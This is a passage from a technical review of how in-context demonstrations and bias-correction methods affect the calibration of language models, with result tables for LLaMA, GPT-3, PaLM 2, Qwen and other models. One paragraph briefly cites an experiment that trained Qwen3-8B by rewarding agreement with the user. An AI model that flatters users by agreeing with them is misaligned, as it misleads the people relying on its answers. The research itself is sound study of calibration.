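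| I-Vanilla, I-Iter, I-Simul | Large labelled validation set | Main run, then training on the judging task, alone or mixed with the main one | All weights |
| Softmax and margin losses | Questions with correct and incorrect candidate answers | 3,000 extra steps for the 3-billion-parameter model | All weights |
| Soft prompt for quantised models | Up to 4,000 questions per dataset, with marked answers | 50 passes | Frozen weights, with gradients |

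## What demonstrations in the prompt do to confidence

Fine-tuning makes a model overconfident mainly because the loss keeps rewarding higher confidence on examples the model already gets right. In-context learning doesn't have this problem because it computes no loss. Demonstrations still change both accuracy and confidence, often by tens of points, and calibration suffers when one changes more than the other.

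### From zero to eight demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The table shows accuracy and ECE for the largest model, in per cent. In RTE, the model judges whether a passage implies a statement. For CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the demonstrations contain written reasoning, and the model writes its own before answering.

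| Dataset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.7 / 8.3 | 93.0 / 16.3 | 94.0 / 13.9 | 96.1 / 12.6 | 96.4 / 11.2 | 96.4 / 8.0 |
| AG's News | 37.0 / 26.1 | 83.0 / 4.3 | 81.7 / 4.9 | 81.0 / 6.7 | 82.1 / 4.9 | 85.5 / 4.7 |
| RTE | 67.2 / 2.3 | 74.2 / 5.1 | 74.7 / 6.0 | 73.8 / 5.0 | 74.8 / 4.8 | 75.2 / 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.6 / 4.8 | 58.9 / 23.2 | 60.8 / 29.0 | 67.5 / 25.3 | 64.4 / 28.3 | 65.3 / 28.9 |

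Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding demonstrations first worsens calibration and then improves it. This pattern fits SST-2 well, where ECE in all three LLaMA models, as well as in Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, was highest with one demonstration and had fallen by more than half with eight. The other datasets fit it less well. On AG's News, the first demonstration greatly improved the 30-billion-parameter model's calibration. On RTE little changed, and on CommonsenseQA ECE rose and stayed high.

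A model can have a low ECE without demonstrations and still be inaccurate, so the low ECEs are not a reason to leave demonstrations out. With an empty prompt, LLaMA-7B had an ECE of only 3.8% on SST-2, but its accuracy was 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

### What the first demonstration changes

For AG's News, Zhang and colleagues also report LLaMA-30B's mean confidence. With no demonstrations, it was 21.4% and accuracy was 37.0%. One demonstration raised confidence to 82.1% and accuracy to 83.0%, bringing them within one percentage point of each other. With eight, confidence was 86.5% and accuracy was 85.5%.

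The 21.4% confirms that the reported confidences are raw probabilities, since normalised confidence can't be below 25% with four labels. Raw probabilities are low when the model assigns much of its probability to words outside the label set. Without demonstrations, mean confidence was 15.6 points below accuracy. Given this gap and an ECE of 26.1%, underconfidence accounted for about 21 of the 26 points.

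The first demonstration probably removed most of this error by showing the model which kind of word comes next. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw the same effect on multiple-choice questions, where listing the options and giving one demonstration moved nearly all the probability onto the answer choices. Normalising the label probabilities might have removed much of the calibration error on AG's News without any demonstrations.

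Other measurements also changed sharply with the first demonstration and only slightly with more. The entropy of the model's prediction on AG's News fell from 3.92 to 0.65 with one demonstration and to 0.44 with eight. The size of the internal representation from which the model computes its prediction rose from 78.8 to 92.3 and then stayed there.

### Underconfidence on SST-2

The peak in LLaMA-30B's ECE on SST-2 is mostly underconfidence. With one demonstration, underconfidence makes up at least 9.3 of the 16.3 points, because overconfidence can't add more than the error rate of 7.0%. Subtracting the error rate in the same way gives at least 7.9 of 13.9 points with two demonstrations, 8.7 of 12.6 with three, 7.6 of 11.2 with four and 4.4 of 8.0 with eight.

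Accuracy on SST-2 jumped to 93% immediately, but confidence rose to match it only after several more demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues attribute miscalibration with few demonstrations partly to uncertainty in the data that a single example can't resolve. A model in this state is more accurate than its confidence suggests. Sending its low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would waste the reviewer's time on correct answers, but would let few confident mistakes through.

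The exact size of the error is less certain. Another table in the same paper gives LLaMA-30B an ECE on SST-2 of 33.9% with one demonstration and 28.7% with eight, with identical accuracies. But its values for two and three demonstrations agree with the main table. If the higher numbers are right, the underconfidence is much larger and persists with eight demonstrations.

### How much the test sets can show

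Zhang and colleagues' zero-shot accuracies indicate the size of their test sets, because each accuracy is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of examples. The accuracies fit 300 examples each for SST-2 and AG's News, 277 for RTE and 56 for CB.

With 300 examples and 83% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions filled all ten bins could have an ECE of up to about 5% by chance. The ECEs of 4% to 7% on AG's News and 5% to 6% on RTE are therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. On SST-2, accuracy is higher and chance variation smaller, so a calibrated model would have an ECE of only 2% or 3%. The rise to 16.3% and the fall to 8.0% are too large to be noise.

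The CB results, however, are not a sound basis for any conclusion about calibration. The dataset's 56 examples leave fewer than six per bin on average, and the reported numbers are inconsistent. Without demonstrations, LLaMA-30B had an accuracy of 50.0% and a mean confidence of 19.3%, so its ECE had to be at least 30.7%, but the main table lists 6.9%. With one demonstration, accuracy had a standard deviation of 30.4 points between runs.

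That standard deviation also seems too large for the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, which draws new demonstrations for each test input. Lucky and unlucky draws would then mostly cancel within a run, and accuracy on 56 examples could have a standard deviation of at most 6.7 points. For Llama-2 7B on SST-2, the limit is 2.9 points, but the reported value is 14.0. Each run therefore probably used the same demonstrations for many or all of its inputs. If so, the published ECEs are closer to an average over ten fixed prompts than to a pooled score, and they hide less prompt-specific miscalibration than they would under the described procedure.

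### New examples and repeated ones

Adding demonstrations makes the prompt longer and gives the model more information about the task. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by repeating a single example. They repeated the review with its label in one version, and in the other they repeated only the review and gave its label once, at the end. The table shows accuracy and ECE for LLaMA-7B on SST-2, in per cent.

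| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different examples | 74.0 / 9.8 | 87.7 / 13.2 | 91.7 / 10.8 | 95.4 / 6.4 |
| One review and its label, repeated | 74.0 / 9.8 | 69.3 / 15.5 | 80.1 / 11.7 | 82.0 / 11.1 |
| One review repeated, labelled once | 74.0 / 9.8 | 66.8 / 20.8 | 65.7 / 22.0 | 60.7 / 21.9 |

Accuracy dipped when a labelled example was repeated twice, but was eight points higher with eight copies than with one, perhaps because the repetition made the format clearer. Using different examples raised accuracy by 21 points and was the only change that lowered ECE. Repeating the review without its label made both accuracy and calibration much worse, so a longer prompt does not help by itself.

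A prompt with eight copies of one example shows only one of the two labels, which can bias the model towards that label. This bias may explain some of the disadvantage of repetition. Eight different reviews with the same label would have made a useful comparison.

### Demonstrations with written reasoning

On CommonsenseQA, the reliability diagrams for four demonstrations show consistent overconfidence, the opposite of the problem on SST-2. ECE was between 25% and 29% with two or more demonstrations. When all the error is overconfidence, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which allows a comparison of the three model sizes. These are the results with four demonstrations, in per cent. OpenBookQA is a set of school science questions.

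| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA: accuracy | 40.6 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| CommonsenseQA: ECE | 23.8 | 31.0 | 28.3 |
| CommonsenseQA: implied mean confidence | 64.4 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| OpenBookQA: accuracy | 45.4 | 58.0 | 64.8 |
| OpenBookQA: ECE | 13.0 | 19.1 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA: implied mean confidence | 58.4 | 77.1 | 85.4 |

Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by 19 points from the smallest model to the largest, while confidence rose by 27. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a person who is curious but blind and paralysed would do, and the right answer is "analyse". The smallest model chose "go somewhere" with 50% confidence, the middle one chose "hear news" with 87%, and the largest chose "go somewhere" with 97%.

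ECE rises from 4.8% with the zero-shot prompt to 23.2% with demonstrations and written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning. A plausible mechanism is that the final answer only repeats a decision already made in the reasoning, as Yaldiz and colleagues found in Qwen3. But Zhang and colleagues' main results don't include a run on these questions with demonstrations and no reasoning, so the increase could come from either.

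When confidence is measured also matters. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured it before, during and after the reasoning in models with different kinds of further training. They found that calibration was inverted during a late stretch of the reasoning in models trained by on-policy distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own outputs. For models trained with reinforcement learning, a method of combining several answers that took account of the position in the reasoning did 6.1 points better than a majority vote.

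### Base models and their fine-tuned variants

Zhang and colleagues also gave the same prompts to three fine-tuned models. Alpaca is LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions, Vicuna is Llama-2 fine-tuned on dialogues, and Llama-2-Chat also had training on human preferences. They conclude that all three are more accurate but less calibrated than their base models, particularly on reasoning tasks. Their detailed results for classification are more mixed. This is accuracy and ECE with eight demonstrations, in per cent:

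| Model (7 billion parameters) | AG's News | RTE | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 83.3 / 7.5 | 69.8 / 6.4 | 95.4 / 6.4 |
| Alpaca | 83.2 / 6.5 | 69.0 / 19.3 | 95.2 / 2.6 |
| Llama-2 | 86.8 / 5.3 | 68.5 / 8.3 | 92.5 / 4.0 |
| Vicuna | 83.2 / 10.9 | 77.0 / 5.2 | 96.8 / 2.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 84.3 / 12.7 | 73.1 / 17.2 | 95.2 / 3.7 |

Compared with its base model, the fine-tuned model had a higher ECE in four of the nine cases and a lower one in five. It was more accurate in only four. (CB is missing here because of its size, and because Alpaca's accuracies on CB are an exact copy of LLaMA-7B's on RTE.)

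These differences would make sense if fine-tuning mostly raises confidence. Higher confidence improves calibration on SST-2, where the LLaMA models were partly underconfident, but causes overconfidence on tasks where the base model's confidence is already about right. Results on multiple-choice questions are more consistent. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on these questions, but that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper attributes part of the damage to benchmarks that score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

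### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Confidence can become better calibrated without becoming more useful for spotting mistakes. In their work on Fact-and-Reflection prompting, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations given to GPT-3 on 229 yes-or-no questions that require reasoning and 100 factual questions. More demonstrations lowered ECE but not MacroCE.

MacroCE depends only on the gap in mean confidence between right and wrong answers, so this result means that extra demonstrations brought GPT-3's confidence closer to its accuracy overall without making its mistakes easier to recognise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that demonstrations help with questions the model can answer but may only make it more confident on questions it can't.

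This is a small experiment on one old model, and the results appear only as a graph. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on CommonsenseQA, where the number of wrong answers above a given confidence grew with the number of demonstrations and with model size. But that number also grows when a model becomes more confident about everything, so it is weak evidence about discrimination.

### Why next-token training might calibrate a model

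LLaMA-30B's average confidence on AG's News matches its accuracy with one example in the prompt, which is surprising because base models aren't trained to report their confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, offers an explanation.

Their theory covers free-text answers as well as labels. It groups a model's possible outputs by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most probable group. With one-token labels, each label is its own group, so confidence is the probability of the most probable label, as in an ordinary classifier.

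The argument starts from the fact that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by a simple correction. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could multiply the probability of every text in its top group by 0.64 and rescale everything to sum to one, which would lower its confidence to 60%. The average loss on these questions would fall by

0.6 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.023

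that is, by 0.023 per question. In general, the correction multiplies the top group's probability by exp(τ(c)), where τ can be any function of the confidence c with values between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect confidence calibration exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its expected loss.

The next step is to assume that the model has already learned any easy correction, since pretraining minimises cross-entropy over an enormous amount of text and developers stop before the loss on new text starts to rise. Earlier theoretical work proves a weaker version of this for neural networks, which is not enough for the argument.

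The remaining question is which corrections are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make a "Paris" answer less probable, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token. Before writing anything, it must therefore estimate how likely it is to answer "Paris", but it doesn't need to determine whether that answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can compute this probability at every point in its answer, a small addition to the network is enough to make the correction, though they do not prove that training would find it.

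Together, these steps predict that a base model will be calibrated whenever it can predict the distribution of its own answers. This is trivial for a classifier with one-token labels, because the model's first output is that distribution. The theory doesn't predict calibration after reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward instead of minimising cross-entropy, or with chain-of-thought, where the model writes its reasoning first and often can't predict its answer until it has finished.

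### Tests of the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. Every prompt contained five demonstrations, written in the style the model was meant to follow, which was a word or phrase, a sentence, or chain-of-thought. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. They measured calibration with smooth ECE.

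Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were not better calibrated than less accurate ones. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

A comparison of three related models gives more direct evidence about the role of the loss. The base model, Mistral 7B, and a version fine-tuned on instructions with cross-entropy were both fairly well calibrated. A further version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a different loss, was clearly not well calibrated.

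A further test used a small LoRA adapter, trained to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. The test covered five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Calibration was poor where the adapter's predictions were poor, as the theory implies. But most of the poor cases used chain-of-thought, so the result partly repeats the comparison between answer styles.

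Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models using chain-of-thought were underconfident on mathematics problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues found overconfidence after written reasoning. The results are compatible because the studies define confidence differently. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning attempts on a question lead to the right answer, and the model assigns 99% probability to whichever answer it reaches. Zhang and colleagues would measure a single attempt and record 99% confidence with 60% accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues would take the most common of 50 answers, which is almost certain to be right, and record 60% confidence.

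### How well the theory fits in-context learning

All these tests used five demonstrations, so they can't show the effect of changing that number. The theory also applies only to prompts that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' work for cases where the prompt affects calibration.

LLaMA-30B's results on AG's News agree with the theory, but its underconfidence on SST-2 at first seems not to. This is possibly because a prompt with a single labelled review could come from many kinds of document, including some in which the next label is "Neutral" or "Mixed". A model calibrated across all these documents should keep some probability for such words, so it will be underconfident on a test that allows only two labels. Further demonstrations would rule out the documents with other labels, which fits the gradual fall in ECE. Nobody appears to have tested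 this explanation, but a simple first test would be to compare raw and normalised confidence at each number of demonstrations.

Alpaca is harder to explain, because its instruction tuning used cross-entropy, like pretraining, yet its ECE on RTE was three times LLaMA's. Cross-entropy training calibrates a model only on the kind of text for which it has brought the expected loss close to its minimum, and training on a small set of instructions may not do that for RTE. The type of loss alone therefore does not determine whether a fine-tuned model is calibrated.

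Reinforcement learning does not always measurably harm calibration either. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with the user. After two passes through the data, ECE was only 0.6 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The training was short, and a stronger reward might have had a larger effect.

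### Current models

Dhar and colleagues published measurements for newer models in October 2026. They normalised the probabilities over the labels, so words outside the label set can't cause underconfidence as they could in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The table shows smooth ECE, in per cent, with randomly chosen demonstrations and before any correction.

| Task | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
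|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a product review describe something hypothetical? (2 labels) | 15.3 | 4.9 | 14.2 | 7.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 21.8 | 6.6 | 20.7 | 11.9 |
| Medical exam questions (4) | 21.8 | 6.0 | 28.8 | 11.3 |
| Should the model call a tool? (3) | 36.4 | 14.2 | 25.6 | 17.7 |

ECE varies widely between models. Qwen3.5-9B has a lower ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four tasks, and Phi-4-mini's ECE is two and a half to four times Qwen's. Every model had a higher ECE when deciding whether to call a tool than on CommonsenseQA, so good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. Demonstrations that resemble the test input lowered each model's average ECE, but by no more than about seven points.

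Adding more demonstrations barely improved calibration. Averaged over Phi, Qwen and Gemma on the study's eight datasets, ECE was 19.0% with three to ten demonstrations and 18.1% with five to fifteen. These ranges leave out the step from zero to one demonstration, where the LLaMA models changed most. On the tool-calling task, Phi's ECE rose with more demonstrations, although its accuracy stayed about the same.

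Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on open-ended questions. The ECE of the models' own answer probabilities was lower where accuracy was higher. Models whose confidence stays high regardless of difficulty would produce this pattern, because their ECE roughly equals their error rate. Xia and colleagues also report that few-shot prompts worked best, but they found this for separate models they trained to estimate confidence, so it is not evidence that demonstrations calibrate a model's own probabilities.

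## Correcting a model's pull towards particular labels

A prompt can push a model towards one label before the model processes the input. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a negative film review followed by a positive one, its accuracy on SST-2 was 88.5%. With the same reviews in the opposite order, accuracy was 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

Bias correction estimates this pull and removes it from the label probabilities. Researchers have proposed many methods since 2021, which differ mainly in how they estimate the bias. Few of these researchers checked whether the model's confidence also became more accurate.

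### Where label bias comes from

Zhao and colleagues identified three sources of bias in GPT-3. The first is majority-label bias, a preference for labels that appear often in the prompt. With a single demonstration, the model often repeats that demonstration's label. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, one demonstration lowered the small GPT-3's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. The model also repeats free-text answers. When it completed facts such as "Obama was born in" after four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from the prompt, although only 24.7% should have.

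Recency bias is a tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, sometimes even when most of the examples have a different label. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. In the fact-completion task, it repeated the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth example's 16.1 points too often.

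Newer models may be biased in the opposite direction. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models show an "anti-recency" bias, which shifts their predictions away from the labels they have just seen. Measuring a model's bias is therefore safer than assuming its direction.

Common-token bias is a model's tendency, learned in pretraining, to favour label names that are frequent in ordinary text, whatever the prompt contains. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset contains equal numbers of both. Across the 14 categories, a label's frequency on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted it.

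These biases often combine into a simple shift towards one label. With one prompt that Zhao and colleagues examined, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, including many negative ones, but it still generally gave positive reviews higher probabilities than negative ones. Raising the threshold for calling a review positive from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. Finding that threshold normally takes labelled examples, but contextual calibration tries to estimate it without any.

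### Contextual calibration

Suppose that the model's probability for a label y is the product of two factors. One is a bias b(y), which is the same for every input, and the other is the evidence e(y, x) that the input x provides:

p(y | x) ∝ b(y) × e(y, x)

An input with no content provides no evidence for any label, so the model's answer to it should reflect the bias alone. Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" where the review would go, keep the rest of the prompt unchanged, and divide:

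corrected(y) ∝ p(y | x) / p(y | "N/A")

For example, say the model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the prediction changes from positive to negative. The model already gave positive a probability of 0.7 without a review, so a review that lowers it to 0.6 is evidence for the negative label.

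With two labels, the method amounts to moving the threshold for a label from 0.5 to the probability the model gives that label when the input is "N/A", here 0.7. To make the estimate more stable, Zhao and colleagues average over "N/A", the empty string and the symbol that masked models use for a gap. The method needs no data, just these few extra queries per prompt.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 before and after the correction, for four different numbers of demonstrations. These results date from 2021 and are mainly of historical interest.

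| Dataset | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 43.9 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 77.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| DBPedia | 22.0 → 59.7 | 79.3 → 85.3 | 84.6 → 86.9 | 82.3 → 86.9 |
| RTE | 57.8 → 57.8 | 62.9 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 66.2 → 65.5 |
| SST-2 | 71.6 → 75.8 | 93.3 → 94.7 | 93.6 → 94.3 | 95.6 → 95.3 |

The gains were large on the two topic datasets and small or absent on RTE and on SST-2 with demonstrations. The correction also made the choice of demonstrations matter less. With four demonstrations on AG's News, the standard deviation across five sets of examples fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. On the same dataset, the correction performed nearly as well as the best weights that Zhao and colleagues could find using the labelled validation set.

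The original paper is ambiguous about how to compute the corrected probabilities, which matters if they are used as confidences. Its general formula applies a softmax to the divided probabilities, whereas later papers compare or rescale them directly. Both versions choose the same label, so the accuracies above are unaffected, but they give different confidences. In the example, a review with a probability of 0.99 for positive would get a corrected probability of 98% with simple rescaling and 80% with the softmax.

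### Inputs that are not as neutral as they look

Contextual calibration depends on "N/A" being neutral, and in some tasks it is not. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) tested the method on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Filling both slots with "N/A" makes them identical, which the model tends to treat as a match. The estimated bias then includes a preference for "yes" that real inputs don't trigger, and dividing by it pushes the model towards "no". With one demonstration per class, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the smallest of three Google models tested, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

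The choice of content-free input affects accuracy even in simple tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man."

Domain-conditional PMI, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2021 in their work on competing synonyms, replaces "N/A" with a short phrase that fits the task. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more probable one thing makes another. For a question about causes, the phrase could be "because", and each answer receives the score

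ln p(y | x) − ln p(y | phrase)

Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so this is the contextual calibration formula with a different denominator. This version was designed to compare answers of any wording, and it needs only a suitable phrase.

However, a single phrase can't capture the vocabulary of a whole dataset. Fei, Hou and colleagues showed why this matters in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), using GPT-J and a set of tweets to be labelled "hate" or "neutral". GPT-J had no preference between the labels when given random English words, but it put the probability of "hate" at 95% when given random words from the tweets. They call this domain-label bias and measure it as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of label probabilities, which is about 0.45 here. In their hypothetical medical example, medical vocabulary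 itself may push a model towards "sick" rather than "healthy", because doctors mostly write about people who are ill.

Their remedy, domain-context calibration, draws random words from the unlabelled texts of the task until it has a nonsense text of average length. It repeats this M = 20 times and divides by the average:

corrected(y) ∝ p(y | x) / [(1/M) Σ p(y | random text_j)]

About 50 unlabelled texts provide enough words for domain-context calibration. Across 24 datasets with eight demonstrations, the method improved macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. On three sets of tweets with strong domain-label bias, GPT-J scored 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with domain-context calibration. Adding demonstrations or using a larger GPT-3 model did not solve the problem on such datasets.

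Another way to avoid domain-label bias is to choose label names unrelated to the task. With "X" and "Y" as the labels for hate speech, GPT-J had almost no domain-label bias, and its uncorrected predictions improved. But keeping the informative names, "hate" and "neutral", and correcting the bias worked best. Fei and colleagues also applied the method to RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning, where it improved performance by 26%, so label bias isn't specific to decoder-only models.

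### Estimating the bias from real inputs

Random words don't make a natural text, and they can interact with the demonstrations in unexpected ways. On QNLI, domain-context calibration also lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, to 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues therefore use real inputs. Their batch calibration takes M unlabelled inputs from the task and subtracts the average log-probability of each label:

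score(y) = ln p(y | x) − (1/M) Σ ln p(y | x_i)

The method requires no extra queries because the model has to classify these inputs anyway. It works well with only about ten of them, and a system that receives its inputs one at a time can update the average after each one.

Prototypical calibration also uses unlabelled inputs but looks for clusters. Every input gives the model a list of label probabilities, which can be seen as a point in space. The method fits a mixture of J normal distributions to these points, one for each class:

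density(p) = Σ α_j N(p; μ_j, Σ_j)

It then matches each cluster to a label and assigns every new input to the cluster with the highest density. This allows curved boundaries between the labels, whereas the other methods only move a straight one. But the fitting starts from random values and can give different results each time, so Zhou and colleagues repeated it 100 times, as the method's inventors had done. The method needed more than 500 unlabelled inputs to give stable results.

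They compared the methods on 13 tasks, including QNLI, with one demonstration per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five sets of demonstrations. PaLM 2-L is the largest of the three models.

| Method | PaLM 2-S, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-S, QNLI | PaLM 2-L, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.2 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 64.7 |
| Contextual | 62.4 | 77.8 | 56.9 | 69.7 |
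| Domain-context | 65.0 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 69.0 |
| Prototypical | 67.7 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 61.0 |
| Batch | 74.4 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 87.9 |

For PaLM 2-S, both methods that use artificial inputs did worse on average than no correction. Prototypical calibration had the best result on some datasets but was unreliable. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 90.0% to 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across sets of demonstrations.

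*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) uses the same subtraction as batch calibration but takes the average over about 100 labelled examples, with equal numbers from each class. It uses the labels only to balance the sample. Balancing removes one source of error in batch calibration, where an average over mostly positive reviews would make even an unbiased model look biased towards the positive label.

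They tested 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. bAbI contains simple reading-comprehension questions with yes-or-no answers.

| Dataset and model | No correction | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, base | 59.0 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| bAbI, instruction-tuned | 86.6 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
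| SNLI, base | 49.0 | 60.7 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| SNLI, instruction-tuned | 53.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MMLU humanities, base | 52.5 | 42.5 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| MMLU humanities, instruction-tuned | 57.6 | 57.3 | 57.6 | 57.4 |

A label bias can make a model look much less capable than it is. On bAbI, the base model gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions before the correction, although "yes" and "no" were right equally often. After the correction, its answers were almost evenly balanced and its accuracy was 29 points higher. The instruction-tuned version was much less biased from the start, and its accuracy rose by only two points. Larger models were also usually less biased than smaller ones, so bias correction is less useful for many of the models people use today.

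On multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, there was little bias to remove, and RBCorr left accuracy almost unchanged. Contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 10 to 14 points, depending on the subject area. RBCorr did help an older model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, on MMLU. It improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms, about as much as PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for particular option letters by reordering the options. For the chat version of the same model, RBCorr improved accuracy by 2.5% and PriDe by 9.6%.

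A correction rarely works as well outside the setting in which it was estimated. Bhatt and Ivanova took corrections from one dataset, model or prompt format and applied them to another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. By this standard, 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, as did 10% between models and 10% between prompt formats, so the correction usually needs to be estimated again when the prompt format changes.

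### Estimating the bias from the demonstrations

Methods that use the test inputs can't be applied until some arrive. The demonstrations are available from the start, and they can also cause bias that "N/A" doesn't reveal. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J sets of news items with the same labels in the same order but different subject matter. When most of the items related to business, including those with other labels, the average probability of "business" on a balanced test set was 0.34. When most related to sports, the probability of "business" was 0.28, and that of "sports" was 0.30, up from 0.25 with the business-related items.

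Their method, In-Context Calibration, takes each of the K demonstrations out of the prompt in turn and has the model classify it with the help of the others. It does this once with the original text, giving P_i, and once with the words in random order, giving R_i. The shuffled version shows what the model associates with the words alone. The prediction is then

corrected(y) ∝ p(y | x) / [(1/K) Σ (λP_i(y) + (1 − λ)R_i(y))]

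with λ usually set to 0.5. This takes two extra queries per demonstration, 16 for a typical prompt in their experiments, but no data beyond the demonstrations themselves.

Jang and colleagues tested OPT, GPT and Llama-2 models on 27 datasets. For Llama-2, average macro-F1 rose by 23%. GPT-J's score rose from 0.48 to 0.60, compared with 0.58 when the method used only the original texts and 0.56 when it used only the shuffled ones. When they replaced the label names with arbitrary numbers, so that GPT-J had to learn the labels' meaning from the demonstrations, the method still raised its score from 0.40 to 0.49. These are all macro-F1 scores, which don't measure calibration.

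All these methods become expensive if the demonstrations change with every input, as they do in systems that search for the most similar examples. Contextual calibration would then need its three extra queries for each input. Tan and colleagues avoid this by using information that the model produces anyway. While it processes the prompt, it assigns a probability to each demonstration's label just before reaching it. The surprise is

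surprise_j = −ln p(y_j | x_j, earlier demonstrations)

A demonstration's surprise is 0.11 if the model gave the right label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability was 0.1. In experiments on four datasets, inserting a more surprising positive demonstration moved later predictions further towards the positive label, and surprising negative demonstrations had the opposite effect.

Surprise calibration feeds these values, with one number per class for each demonstration, into a small recurrent network. The network outputs an adjustment a(y) for each label:

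ln corrected(y) = ln p(y | x) + a(y), up to rescaling

Tan and colleagues train the network on labelled examples to minimise the cross-entropy of the corrected predictions. With three retrieved demonstrations, average accuracy on eight datasets rose from 74.1% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Batch calibration reached 76.5% and 78.8% respectively. Contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 72.8%, even though it re-estimated the bias for every input.

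### Labels of several tokens

Contextual calibration can fail badly when labels differ in length. Zhao and colleagues scored a longer label by its first token alone. Multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens instead gives a long label a tiny probability for almost any input, including "N/A", and dividing by the "N/A" probability can then give an enormous result.

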